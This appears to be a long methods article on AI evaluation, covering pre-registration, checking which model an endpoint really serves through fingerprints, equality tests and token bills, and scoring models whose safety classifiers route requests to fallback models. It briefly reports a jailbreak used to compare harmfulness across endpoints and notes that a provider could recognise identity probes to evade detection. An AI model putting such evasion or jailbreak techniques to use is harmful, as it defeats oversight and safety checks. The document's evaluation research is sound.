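Here SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, "plan" is the file with the protocol and tasks, r is a long random number, and ‖ means joining the two. After the test, the evaluators release r and the plan, or show them to an auditor if the tasks must stay secret. Anyone who has both can recompute c and check that it matches. To replace the plan unnoticed, the evaluators would need a different file with the same hash, and no practical way to find one is publicly known. Without r, an outsider who had narrowed the plan down to a few thousand possibilities could identify it by hashing each one and comparing the result with c.

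A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the evaluators published its hash. The hash contains no date, so a third party has to record when they published it. A match does not show that the evaluators had not already run the test, that they followed the plan, or which model answered. It also does not show that there was only one plan. Evaluators could publish one hash of "A will win" and another of "B will win", then reveal only the correct prediction.

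Ordinary registrations also have the last weakness if researchers can keep them private. Thomas and colleagues point to two existing safeguards. The registration website AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF, a larger registry, makes plans public after an embargo. Evaluators who use hashes could similarly post every hash in one public list under their own name and publish the plan behind each one by a fixed date.

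### Two registered studies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They measured how often 12 model entries (some were the same model with reasoning switched on or off) did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, then asked the models to predict those rates. They developed their methods on one part of the data and held back the test conditions in the rest. Before scoring the predictions on the held-back conditions, which they did only once, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if a claim failed.

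Nine outcomes held, one held in part and three did not. One of the failures concerned a method of predicting behaviour from newly generated test situations. In the development data, the correlation between predicted and measured rates rose by 0.22 when the generator saw the real test questions. In the test data, the change was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09. Without the test data, the paper could have reported a sizeable improvement that was not there. The researchers had also expected to show that large models were no better than small ones at describing themselves. The difference was close to zero, but the interval was too wide to rule out a modest advantage for large models, so they weakened the claim.

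The registration has two weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar keep the document in their own code repository, where dates normally come from the author's computer, so it is weaker evidence of timing than an entry in an independent registry. One of the main findings in the abstract, that models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general, comes from an analysis they added after seeing the test results. They label this analysis descriptive in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, where they call the effect "robust". A related registered prediction, that models would understate their rates overall, held.

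The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested people in a randomised trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody could have run this trial quickly and in secret before registering it, so its registration deserves more trust than one for a test of a released model.

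The registered primary outcome was completion of three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

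Later analyses are more favorable to AI. A statistical model that pools all five tasks, which the team built after the low success rates became clear, estimates that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The abstract labels this analysis post hoc. For cell culture, a secondary outcome, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The paper's discussion states that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", a stronger claim than these results support, especially as the team tested four separate tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. Readers can see from the registration which result had priority.

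Hong and colleagues also changed their plan and disclosed how. They replaced the registered statistical test with one suited to small counts. After the trial ended, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach the original. The people who analysed the data did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not tell which group the lower threshold would help. Such a late change to the primary outcome would otherwise be alarming. An evaluator comparing two AI models could blind the analysis in a similar way by having a colleague replace the models' names with codes until the team has settled every disputed task.

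### How common registration is

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects AI test results and their documentation, and a survey made with it of 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The tool has a field for a link to a pre-registration, and none of the 635 benchmarks had it filled in.

This shows only that the tool had recorded no link; registrations may still exist. The field describes a benchmark, whereas evaluators usually register a particular test. Software fills most of the fields from existing sources, and it had matching documentation for only 211 of the benchmarks. The other field that Reuel and colleagues report at 0.0%, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on developers volunteering the information. Still, the survey gives little reason to suspect that there are many unrecorded registrations. The temperature setting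 was missing for 94% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the maximum answer length for 96%. Evaluators who do not report such settings probably did not register them either.

Official guidance puts only mild pressure on evaluators to pre-register. NIST took comments on its January draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmark tests. They fall into three groups: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. This order encourages evaluators to decide what they want to know before they start. But the agency's announcement does not mention pre-registration, and an early decision does not bind evaluators if they keep it private.

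### Cost, exploration and finding a model's best performance

Researchers disagree about whether pre-registration is useful when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote of experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because researchers can afford to keep trying until they get a good result. This is convincing about the danger, but less so about registration as the remedy, since cheap experiments are also the easiest to run before registering. For these, using new models or sealed tasks matters more than the registration form.

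Pre-registering an expensive evaluation adds relatively little staff time, because evaluators have to make most of the decisions in the plan anyway. A METR measurement, for example, already takes a week or more. Carro and colleagues also argue that planning saves money by exposing problems before the expensive part begins. Still, a detailed plan may take days to write, and developers often test a model shortly before its release. A small team checking whether a chatbot suits its own customers has less to gain from pre-registering, unless it intends to publish a comparison.

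Pre-registration is useful even when AI researchers share their code. Shared code lets anyone rerun a suspicious result using the analysis that the researchers chose, but it does not show the fourteen prompts that they tried and dropped. Few reviewers have the time or budget to look for alternatives.

Pre-registration could also discourage exploration, which is how researchers have found many surprising behaviours of AI models. Neither Vaccaro's template nor PREP-Eval forbids exploration, and researchers can report an unexpected finding as exploratory and register a follow-up test. The greater risk is that readers and reviewers will treat exploratory findings as worthless, which would give researchers a reason not to label them that way.

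Prompts are harder to pre-register. A model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, so evaluators have to search for a good one to find out what the model can do. Freezing the prompt too early could make a capable model look weak. In a safety test, that error could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Evaluators can handle much of this by registering how they will search for a prompt instead of the prompt itself. The plan would set aside some tasks for tuning, as METR does for its harness, give each model the same number of attempts or the same budget, and state when tuning stops. The evaluators would then freeze the best prompt for each model and run it once on the remaining tasks. Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings on six smaller models and froze them before testing the largest ones, then checked that tuning separately for the large models would have added little.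 A comparison with equal budgets may still be unfair because evaluators may be more familiar with how one model behaves, but readers can at least see how much effort went into tuning for each.

The value of pre-registration depends on the claim. It adds little when evaluators want to show that a model can carry out a particular attack at all, because one verified success is enough, even if it took 500 prompts to get. It matters when they claim a success rate or a lead over another model, because searching for prompts that work inflates both. It also matters when a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, since the model may fail only because the evaluators didn't try hard enough. For that claim, the plan should set a minimum effort, including the number of prompts, the tools, the computing budget and the evaluators' skills.

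## Establishing which model was tested

Evaluators can name an exact model version in a pre-registered plan and follow the plan fully, but a different model may still produce the answers. An evaluator who uses an endpoint controls only the requests, while the company behind the endpoint decides which machine handles them, what text to add and which model replies. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence of model identity, the match between the model named in a report and the model, version and settings that produced the answers.

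### What a model name can refer to

A name like "Llama 4 Maverick" can refer to several things, including the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did for Llama 4, evaluators can run the model on their own machines and confirm by hash that they have the right files. Many evaluators instead pay a company to run it. These companies often compress the weights, for instance by storing each number in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Some providers declared the precision of their weights and others did not, and prices for a single model differed as much as thirtyfold.

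A model name can refer to a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". A name without a date is often an alias that the developer moves to newer versions. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4o" from the May 2024 version to the August 2024 version. Developers usually announce such moves in their documentation, but a test script that uses the alias keeps running without an error. A test that spans the move therefore mixes results from two versions.

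People often use "model" to mean the weights together with particular settings and a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Parikh tested 15 endpoints that sold DeepSeek V4 Flash. At 11 of them, the model reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls. At three it never did, and at one it did on 38% of calls.

Buyers mostly care about the service they receive, which includes safety filters, tools and the software that distributes requests among servers. Some developers announce that a fallback model will handle certain blocked requests. But a reseller can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and a routing fault can send requests to the wrong servers.

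| What the name refers to | How it can change unnoticed | What can reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A provider serves another model or compresses the weights | A hash of the files, for evaluators who run the model themselves; otherwise tests of the answers |
| Dated version | A developer moves an alias | A dated name in the requests and logs |
| Weights with settings and system prompt | A provider adds a prompt or switches reasoning off | Token bills; statistical comparison with other providers |
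| Service | A router or filter sends some requests elsewhere | Logs of every request; repeated checks during the test |

### Reflection 70B, Llama 4 and misrouted Claude requests

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the best open model in the world. Outsiders who ran the published weights could not reproduce its scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private endpoint, where the model did better. The testers could not check that the endpoint ran the published weights, so its scores could not establish how well those weights performed. Users then posted replies from the endpoint suggesting that Anthropic's Claude was answering. The following month Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had worked on the model, released material for reproducing the results.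 He reported lower scores on two mathematics benchmarks, attributed the original scores to a bug in the evaluation code, and denied that the endpoint had used another company's model. The suspicion about Claude remains unproven.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it had not released. Both versions were in some sense Llama 4 Maverick, so the name in the headline was correct but didn't show which one had been tested. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version to its ranking, where it came in around 32nd place. Meta had also tried many variants on the site in private, which creates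 a selection problem in addition to the question of which model was tested.

A service can also malfunction when the developer, the name and the weights are all correct. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 around August 31 could have recorded every setting correctly and still measured a faulty service.

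### Unofficial resellers in published research

Evaluators can be least sure which model they tested when they buy access from someone other than the developer or a known partner. Researchers do this because official access is expensive, or because companies such as OpenAI do not sell it in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these unofficial resellers shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another). They define a shadow API as a service that sells access with its own credentials, gets around the developer's regional limits and does not document where it sends requests. OpenRouter does not count because it discloses its routing.

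Zhang and colleagues first searched papers from two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used language models through an API called at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of these APIs, and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 have since closed, so nobody can now check what those four served. Zhang and colleagues object to researchers attributing results to a named model when neither the researchers nor their readers can tell whether that model produced them, though they do not treat buying from a reseller as misconduct.

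For a closer audit, Zhang and colleagues took eight models from each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all, and compared them with the developers' own APIs between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a few chosen questions and measures how much its replies differ from those of known models. At 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a model other than the advertised one. Two services advertised GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the replies most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. At another, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

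Errors by the tool are unlikely to explain most of these results. In a trial with endpoints the team had set up itself, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. But the trial covered only three honest endpoints, and the tool can misidentify a model even when it correctly detects that the model is not the advertised one. The two suspect GPT-5 endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly score that high. Perhaps the endpoints ran a model for which LLMmap had no reference, or sent easy and difficult questions to different models.

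Substituting a cheaper model does not explain every case either. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In another, an endpoint sold as "DeepSeek-Chat" matched an older dated version of DeepSeek's chat model. DeepSeek has repeatedly moved that alias to newer models, so the reseller may not have updated its endpoint.

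The largest fall in accuracy occurred at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. They also mention truncated inputs, altered prompts and wrong settings as possible causes that a fingerprint check would miss, and they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. A paper that reported 37% as Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on medical questions would greatly understate it, even if that model had given every answer.

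Safety results also differed between the official and resellers' endpoints. When the team used a known trick to get harmful answers out of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official endpoint's answers scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale, while the resellers' scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated how easily people can misuse the official model.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conclusion. A difference in accuracy, speed or safety shows that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but not why. They claim evidence of substitution only when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat even a match as support, not proof. They draw no conclusion about intent, which is sensible because a reseller may itself have bought access from someone who made the swap. However, they call an endpoint's advertised name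 a "deceptive model claim" when the endpoint's fingerprint matches another model. They define the term as a mismatch between the claim and the evidence, but many readers will take "deceptive" to mean that somebody lied, so "mismatched" would have been safer.

A plausible benchmark score is weak evidence of which model was tested. The international measurement network advises evaluators to compare their first results with published ones, which can expose a large fault like the one on MedQA. But this comparison might not distinguish Qwen2.5-7B from the real GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, where they scored 42.9% and 44.6%. Their scores differed clearly only on the mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

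### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Parikh uses a simpler fingerprint, which anyone can check by reading the models' answers. It relies on each model's tendency to repeat certain answers. Most models answer "lavender" when asked to name a smell, but one that answers "petrichor" once tends to do so again. Parikh sent 94 models 96 requests, such as "Name a poet. Reply with one word only.", at least eight times each and counted the answers. These counts form each model's profile.

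The next step is to put the same questions to the endpoint under test. For every candidate model m, Parikh then calculates how well its profile predicts the endpoint's answers:

score(m) = Σ log [ (n_m(c, a) + 0.1) / (N_m(c) + 0.1 × V_c) ]

The sum runs over every question c and the answer a that the endpoint gave to it. In model m's profile, n_m(c, a) is the number of times the model gave that answer, and N_m(c) is its total number of answers to the question. V_c is the number of distinct answers to the question across all the models' profiles, plus one. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a model's profile would rule the model out, because the fraction would be zero and its logarithm minus infinity. The candidate with the highest score is the match.

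Suppose there are two candidates, X and Y, and three questions. Each model has answered each question eight times, and the two models together have given two different answers to each question. V_c is therefore 3, and the denominator of every fraction is 8 + 0.3 = 8.3.

| Question | X's profile | Y's profile | Endpoint's answer | Fraction for X | Fraction for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a smell | petrichor 6, lavender 2 | petrichor 1, lavender 7 | petrichor | 6.1/8.3 = 0.73 | 1.1/8.3 = 0.13 |
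| Name a bird | robin 5, wren 3 | robin 8 | robin | 5.1/8.3 = 0.61 | 8.1/8.3 = 0.98 |
| Name a poet | Neruda 5, Rumi 3 | Neruda 8 | Rumi | 3.1/8.3 = 0.37 | 0.1/8.3 = 0.01 |

Adding the natural logarithms gives −1.78 for X and −6.46 for Y, so X is the match. The three answers are about 108 times as probable under X's profile as under Y's. "Robin" slightly favours Y, but "Rumi" strongly favours X because Y never gave that answer. X gave it only three times in eight, so comparing only each model's most common answers would have missed the most useful evidence.

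Parikh's method picked the right model out of 94 candidates 92.5% of the time when given one answer to each of 40 questions, compared with 1.1% for a random guess. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten answers and 98.4% with all 96. In a blind test, Parikh queried ten of the models through another company under code names, and the method identified all ten. A system prompt makes the method less reliable. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and an invented persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16.

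Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter that together sold 13 open models, asking each endpoint all 96 questions four times. The audit cost $7.20. Answers from 92 of the endpoints matched the advertised model. The shadow APIs did far worse, but that audit covered unofficial resellers of mostly proprietary models, while Parikh's covered documented providers of models that anyone may run.

One of the four exceptions was probably due to a reasoning setting. An endpoint selling Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched the older Kimi K2, which does not reason before answering. When Parikh switched reasoning off at other providers of K2.5, those that gave usable answers also matched K2. Two more cases remain unresolved. An endpoint selling DeepSeek V4 Flash matched different models on different days, and Mistral's own API for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closer to a later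 Mistral release. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name, or a fixed piece of added text may have shifted the answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend buying directly from the developer wherever possible. This avoids resellers, but as the Mistral case shows, it can still leave doubt about which model was tested.

The method always returns one of a set of known models, so it will identify an unknown model as the most closely related one in that set. A provider could also recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, but has not tested this.

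Partial substitution is a harder problem. If a service sends a share q of requests elsewhere at random, n test questions will all miss the substitute with probability

P = (1 − q)^n

Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, so a 40-question test would have had a 73% chance (0.992^40) of including no affected request. Even a few odd answers among the 40 might not have changed the best match. Substitution is also often not random. The safety filter that diverted 200 of model A's tasks would not block a request to name a bird, so model A would have passed Parikh's test perfectly.

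### The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick

The remaining exception in the audit is the clearest case of substitution. A provider on OpenRouter offered Llama 4 Maverick in 8-bit form. The provider's answers matched those of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The result was the same four days later, and again with a system prompt.

Parikh found two further signs. Two of three replies to a question about the model's name and maker identified it as Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. Models often misidentify themselves, so this alone would be weak evidence, but replies from two other providers of Maverick named Llama and Meta every time. The second sign was the number of tokens billed. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and each family of models splits text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the endpoint charged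 for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Providers of Gemma 4 charged for the same numbers, and providers of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21.

Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on October 14, 2026. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By October 20 the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. Parikh does not name the provider in the paper, but the name appears in the released transcripts. The evidence does not show whether the swap was deliberate or a configuration mistake.

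OpenRouter chooses a provider when users don't. On the day of the audit, it sent four of ten such requests for Llama 4 Maverick to the endpoint that served Google's Gemma. An evaluator who ran tasks that day without choosing a provider might have published a score for Maverick that was partly based on Gemma's answers.

### Equality tests, token bills and false alarms

An equality test examines whether two endpoints give the same mix of answers. Evaluators ask a trusted endpoint and the one under test the same questions many times, then measure the distance between the two sets of answers. They then shuffle the labels showing which endpoint each answer came from, measure the distance again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. According to Parikh, the inventors of a method called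 Model Equality Testing used it on 31 endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's own weights.

Such a test can detect compression and altered settings, which a fingerprint may miss, but it cannot identify what has changed. When Parikh compared each OpenRouter endpoint with other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed significantly, and 18 of those still matched the advertised model. The comparison also depends on a sound reference. Both genuine Maverick endpoints failed the test, probably because Parikh's reference pool included answers from the Gemma endpoint.

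Added prompts cause many of the false alarms. Parikh cites AgentProv, which tested honest endpoints that served the right model but put extra text before the user's message. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected them 67% of the time, and another test 53%. The trial by Zhang and colleagues was not designed to test added prompts. In it, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected only about 5% of honest endpoints but missed 19% of substitutions.

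Whether these are false alarms depends on what the model's name refers to. If a claim is about the weights, a hidden prompt makes an honest provider look dishonest. If it is about the model as its developer serves it, a provider who adds a prompt is selling something different and should fail the test.

Token bills help to distinguish a substituted model from the advertised model with added text, because providers usually charge for text they add. Evaluators can send the same short message to several providers of a model and compare the number of input tokens billed. In Parikh's audit, 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more tokens than their competitors, but 15 of those 19 still matched the advertised model. A surplus is therefore a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself indicate substitution. If the surplus is the same for short and long messages, someone has probably added a fixed text.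 If it disappears when evaluators send their own system prompt, that prompt has probably replaced a default one. This almost happened with the odd Kimi K2.5 endpoint, where the surplus fell from 19 tokens to 1.

Prompts to developers' own models can also include hidden text. A one-line question about the date was billed as 12 input tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. Parikh sent both through OpenRouter, so it is unclear whether xAI or OpenRouter added the text. It is also unclear what the text contained. Some additions don't appear in the bill. Five models gave the correct date, which they can only have received from outside, although the bill showed no extra tokens.

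### The allegation that Claude answered for Kimi

In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of large-scale substitution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests for its Kimi models to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, from 5,380 accounts that it considers fraudulent. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

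Anthropic could observe the requests on its own servers, which is better evidence than a fingerprint. But it competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot check from the published counts and examples whether the accounts belonged to Moonshot. Anthropic also calls the forwarding silent, but later says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. It does not estimate what share of Kimi's traffic was involved, so nobody can say how many published Kimi scores might contain answers from Claude. As 林 points out, outside teams can test published weights, but only the operator's records can show which model answered in an online service.

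Anthropic similarly accuses DeepSeek of looking for requests from coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode and forwarding some of them to Claude Opus. DeepSeek had not answered Bloomberg's inquiry, which was sent outside office hours. If the accusation is true, the answers to one-word questions sent directly to DeepSeek could have matched DeepSeek's model perfectly even though Claude answered some tasks in a coding benchmark. Evaluators should therefore mix their identity checks in with the test's tasks and send them through the same harness and account.

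### A minimum identity record

No single check covers all these cases, but a short record would let readers see what evaluators checked and later re-examine which model was tested. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report the endpoint's full address, the claimed version, the date of access and the price tier. They also ask them to repeat a few identity questions daily or every few thousand requests, and to keep the raw responses. The record below adds the information needed for the other cases and is filled in for the invented model A.

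| Entry | What to state | Example for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the claim | Weights, dated version, configured model or service | Dated version, as its developer serves it |
| Names | The exact name in the requests and every name in the replies or logs | Model A, November version; a second model also appears in the logs |
| Route | Endpoint address, provider and price tier; any router or reseller | Developer's own endpoint, standard price |
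| Weights | For open models, file hash and precision | Not public |
| Settings | System prompt, reasoning, temperature and limits | As in the registered plan |
| Dates | First and last request | November 2 to 6, 2026 |
| Identity checks | Method, timing and all results, including failures | 40 one-word questions before, during and after the test; all three rounds matched |
| Token bill | Input tokens charged for one fixed message | 12 each time |
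| Other answers | Number from another or an unknown model | 200 of 1,000 |
| Logs | Where they are, and who compared them with the report | Public archive; a colleague outside the project |

Most of this takes almost no effort, because the harness can save it automatically. The model's name in a reply is not fully reliable, because the server fills it in and a dishonest reseller can write anything there. It is still worth reading, since the raw logs exposed the mislabelled model in Loi's study.

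Zhang and colleagues say researchers should not present results as representative of the named model if its endpoint fails any of their checks, which include an equality test. This rule is sensible for claims about the official service but too strict for claims about the weights, because added prompts often cause a failure. Evaluators who cannot establish which model they tested can still publish what they measured if they state in the headline which endpoint they tested, on what dates, and that its operator sold it as model A.

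## Reporting a test partly answered by another model

An identity record can contain two model names even when the provider has disclosed the substitution. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some of the requests sent to Fable 5. Evaluators had to decide whether those answers should count towards Fable 5's score, and they made different choices.

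### How Fable 5 handed over requests

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners. It also has additional classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen users' requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to train other models on Claude's answers, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development.

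How Anthropic handled a flagged request depended on where it came from. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answered and the user got a notice. In the Messages API, Anthropic blocked the request by default and returned a refusal with a category. Developers could retry on another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback, in which case the response recorded the switch. Claude Code always fell back automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that it recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who saved only the answers would not have known about it.

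Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws, then inspected the conversations and found no refusals. The lack of refusals is surprising given how broadly the cybersecurity classifiers worked, but it does not rule out fallback, because Claude Code answers a flagged request with Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. A fallback would appear in the log events.

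Anthropic initially used a different safeguard for requests about building frontier language models. It described this safeguard in the first version of the system card, but users could not see when it affected an answer. After criticism, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback to an Opus model and disclosed the change in the card's changelog on June 11. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering in the first two days could have recorded every fallback and still not known which answers the safeguard had affected.

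The same changelog corrects a labelling mistake. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 for some parts of the card and Fable 5 for others, and in three sections on benchmark results it had labelled Fable's figures "Mythos".

### Three scores from one test

Suppose an evaluator gives a model n tasks. Let xᵢ be 1 if task i ends in a correct answer and 0 if it does not. Let sᵢ be 1 if the requested model completed the task itself, and 0 if a classifier blocked it or another model contributed. The evaluator can then calculate three quantities:

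ability on self-answered tasks = Σ sᵢxᵢ / Σ sᵢ

performance of the service with fallback = Σ xᵢ / n

performance with blocked tasks scored zero = Σ sᵢxᵢ / n

The first formula shows how good the model is when it is allowed to finish. The second shows what customers get if they accept answers from either model. The third shows what they get from the requested model alone, for example through an API connection with fallback turned off.

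Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three for a later version of the model, released in September. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, the fallbacks assisted with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it completed without help. The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where the fallbacks assisted with 23 of 267 tasks.

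| Quantity | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on self-answered tasks | 28/67 = 41.8% | 211/244 = 86.5% |
| Service with fallback | 60/262 = 22.9% | 227/267 = 85.0% |
| Blocked tasks scored zero | 28/262 = 10.7% | 211/267 = 79.0% |

On SRE Bench, the highest figure is almost four times the lowest, even though the grades are the same. On Terminal-Bench, the three figures are within 8 points of one another because the classifiers intervened less often.

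If d is the share of tasks that the classifiers divert, the quantities are related as follows:

service = (1 − d) × self-answered ability + d × success rate on diverted tasks

blocked as zero = (1 − d) × self-answered ability

The second equation shows why the zero-scored figure is a poor measure of ability. If a classifier prevents a model from completing half its tasks and the model solves 90% of the rest, it scores 45%, the same as a model that completes every task and solves 45% of them.

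### What the evaluators chose

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, published the service score. It scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, which put the model in first place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in place of Fable 5, mostly science questions, and Artificial Analysis disclosed both this share and the fallback model in its announcement. It had tested Fable 5 before release with Anthropic's support.

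A blended score tends to understate the difference between Fable 5 and its fallback, Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions for it. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as it had when tested alone, a 7-point overall lead would come entirely from the other 91%, where Fable 5 would lead by about 7.7 points.

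Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports two sets of scores. The main set includes answers from Opus 4.8, because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. The second set counts every refusal as a failure. This lowered the overall Vals Index only slightly, from about 75.1% to 74.9%, but Fable 5's score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th.

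Together, the two GPQA figures set limits on how accurately Fable 5 answered the questions that reached it, though neither measures this directly. If both come from the same run, the difference of 37.6 points is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal. The classifiers must therefore have diverted at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most the 44.4% that Fable 5 did not answer correctly itself. Fable 5, which placed 94th, was thus right on between 89% and 100% of the questions it was allowed to answer.

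The 93.18% is not much evidence of Fable 5's ability either. Opus 4.8 scored 92.42% without any help, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and both scores have a margin of about 2 points. This comparison therefore can't show whether Fable 5 was better at science than its predecessor.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of long professional tasks, separates "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 completed alone, from those to which Opus 4.8 contributed. It also gives a composite pass rate for all tasks. This is the most informative of the four approaches, because readers can see the results for each group. However, the paper's main results table lists the composite under Claude Code and Fable 5, with no mention of Opus 4.8.

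ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5 because of a different policy. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private test questions. It offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions. Going without a score was reasonable, since a leaked question could spoil the results of every later model.

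### Why self-answered tasks are a selected subset

The score on self-answered tasks may be a biased measure of the model because classifiers do not pick at random which tasks go to another model. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured how selective the classifiers were in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*. Between June 9 and 12, they entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 once each, and two reviewers independently recorded whether Fable 5 had answered each question or handed it to another model.

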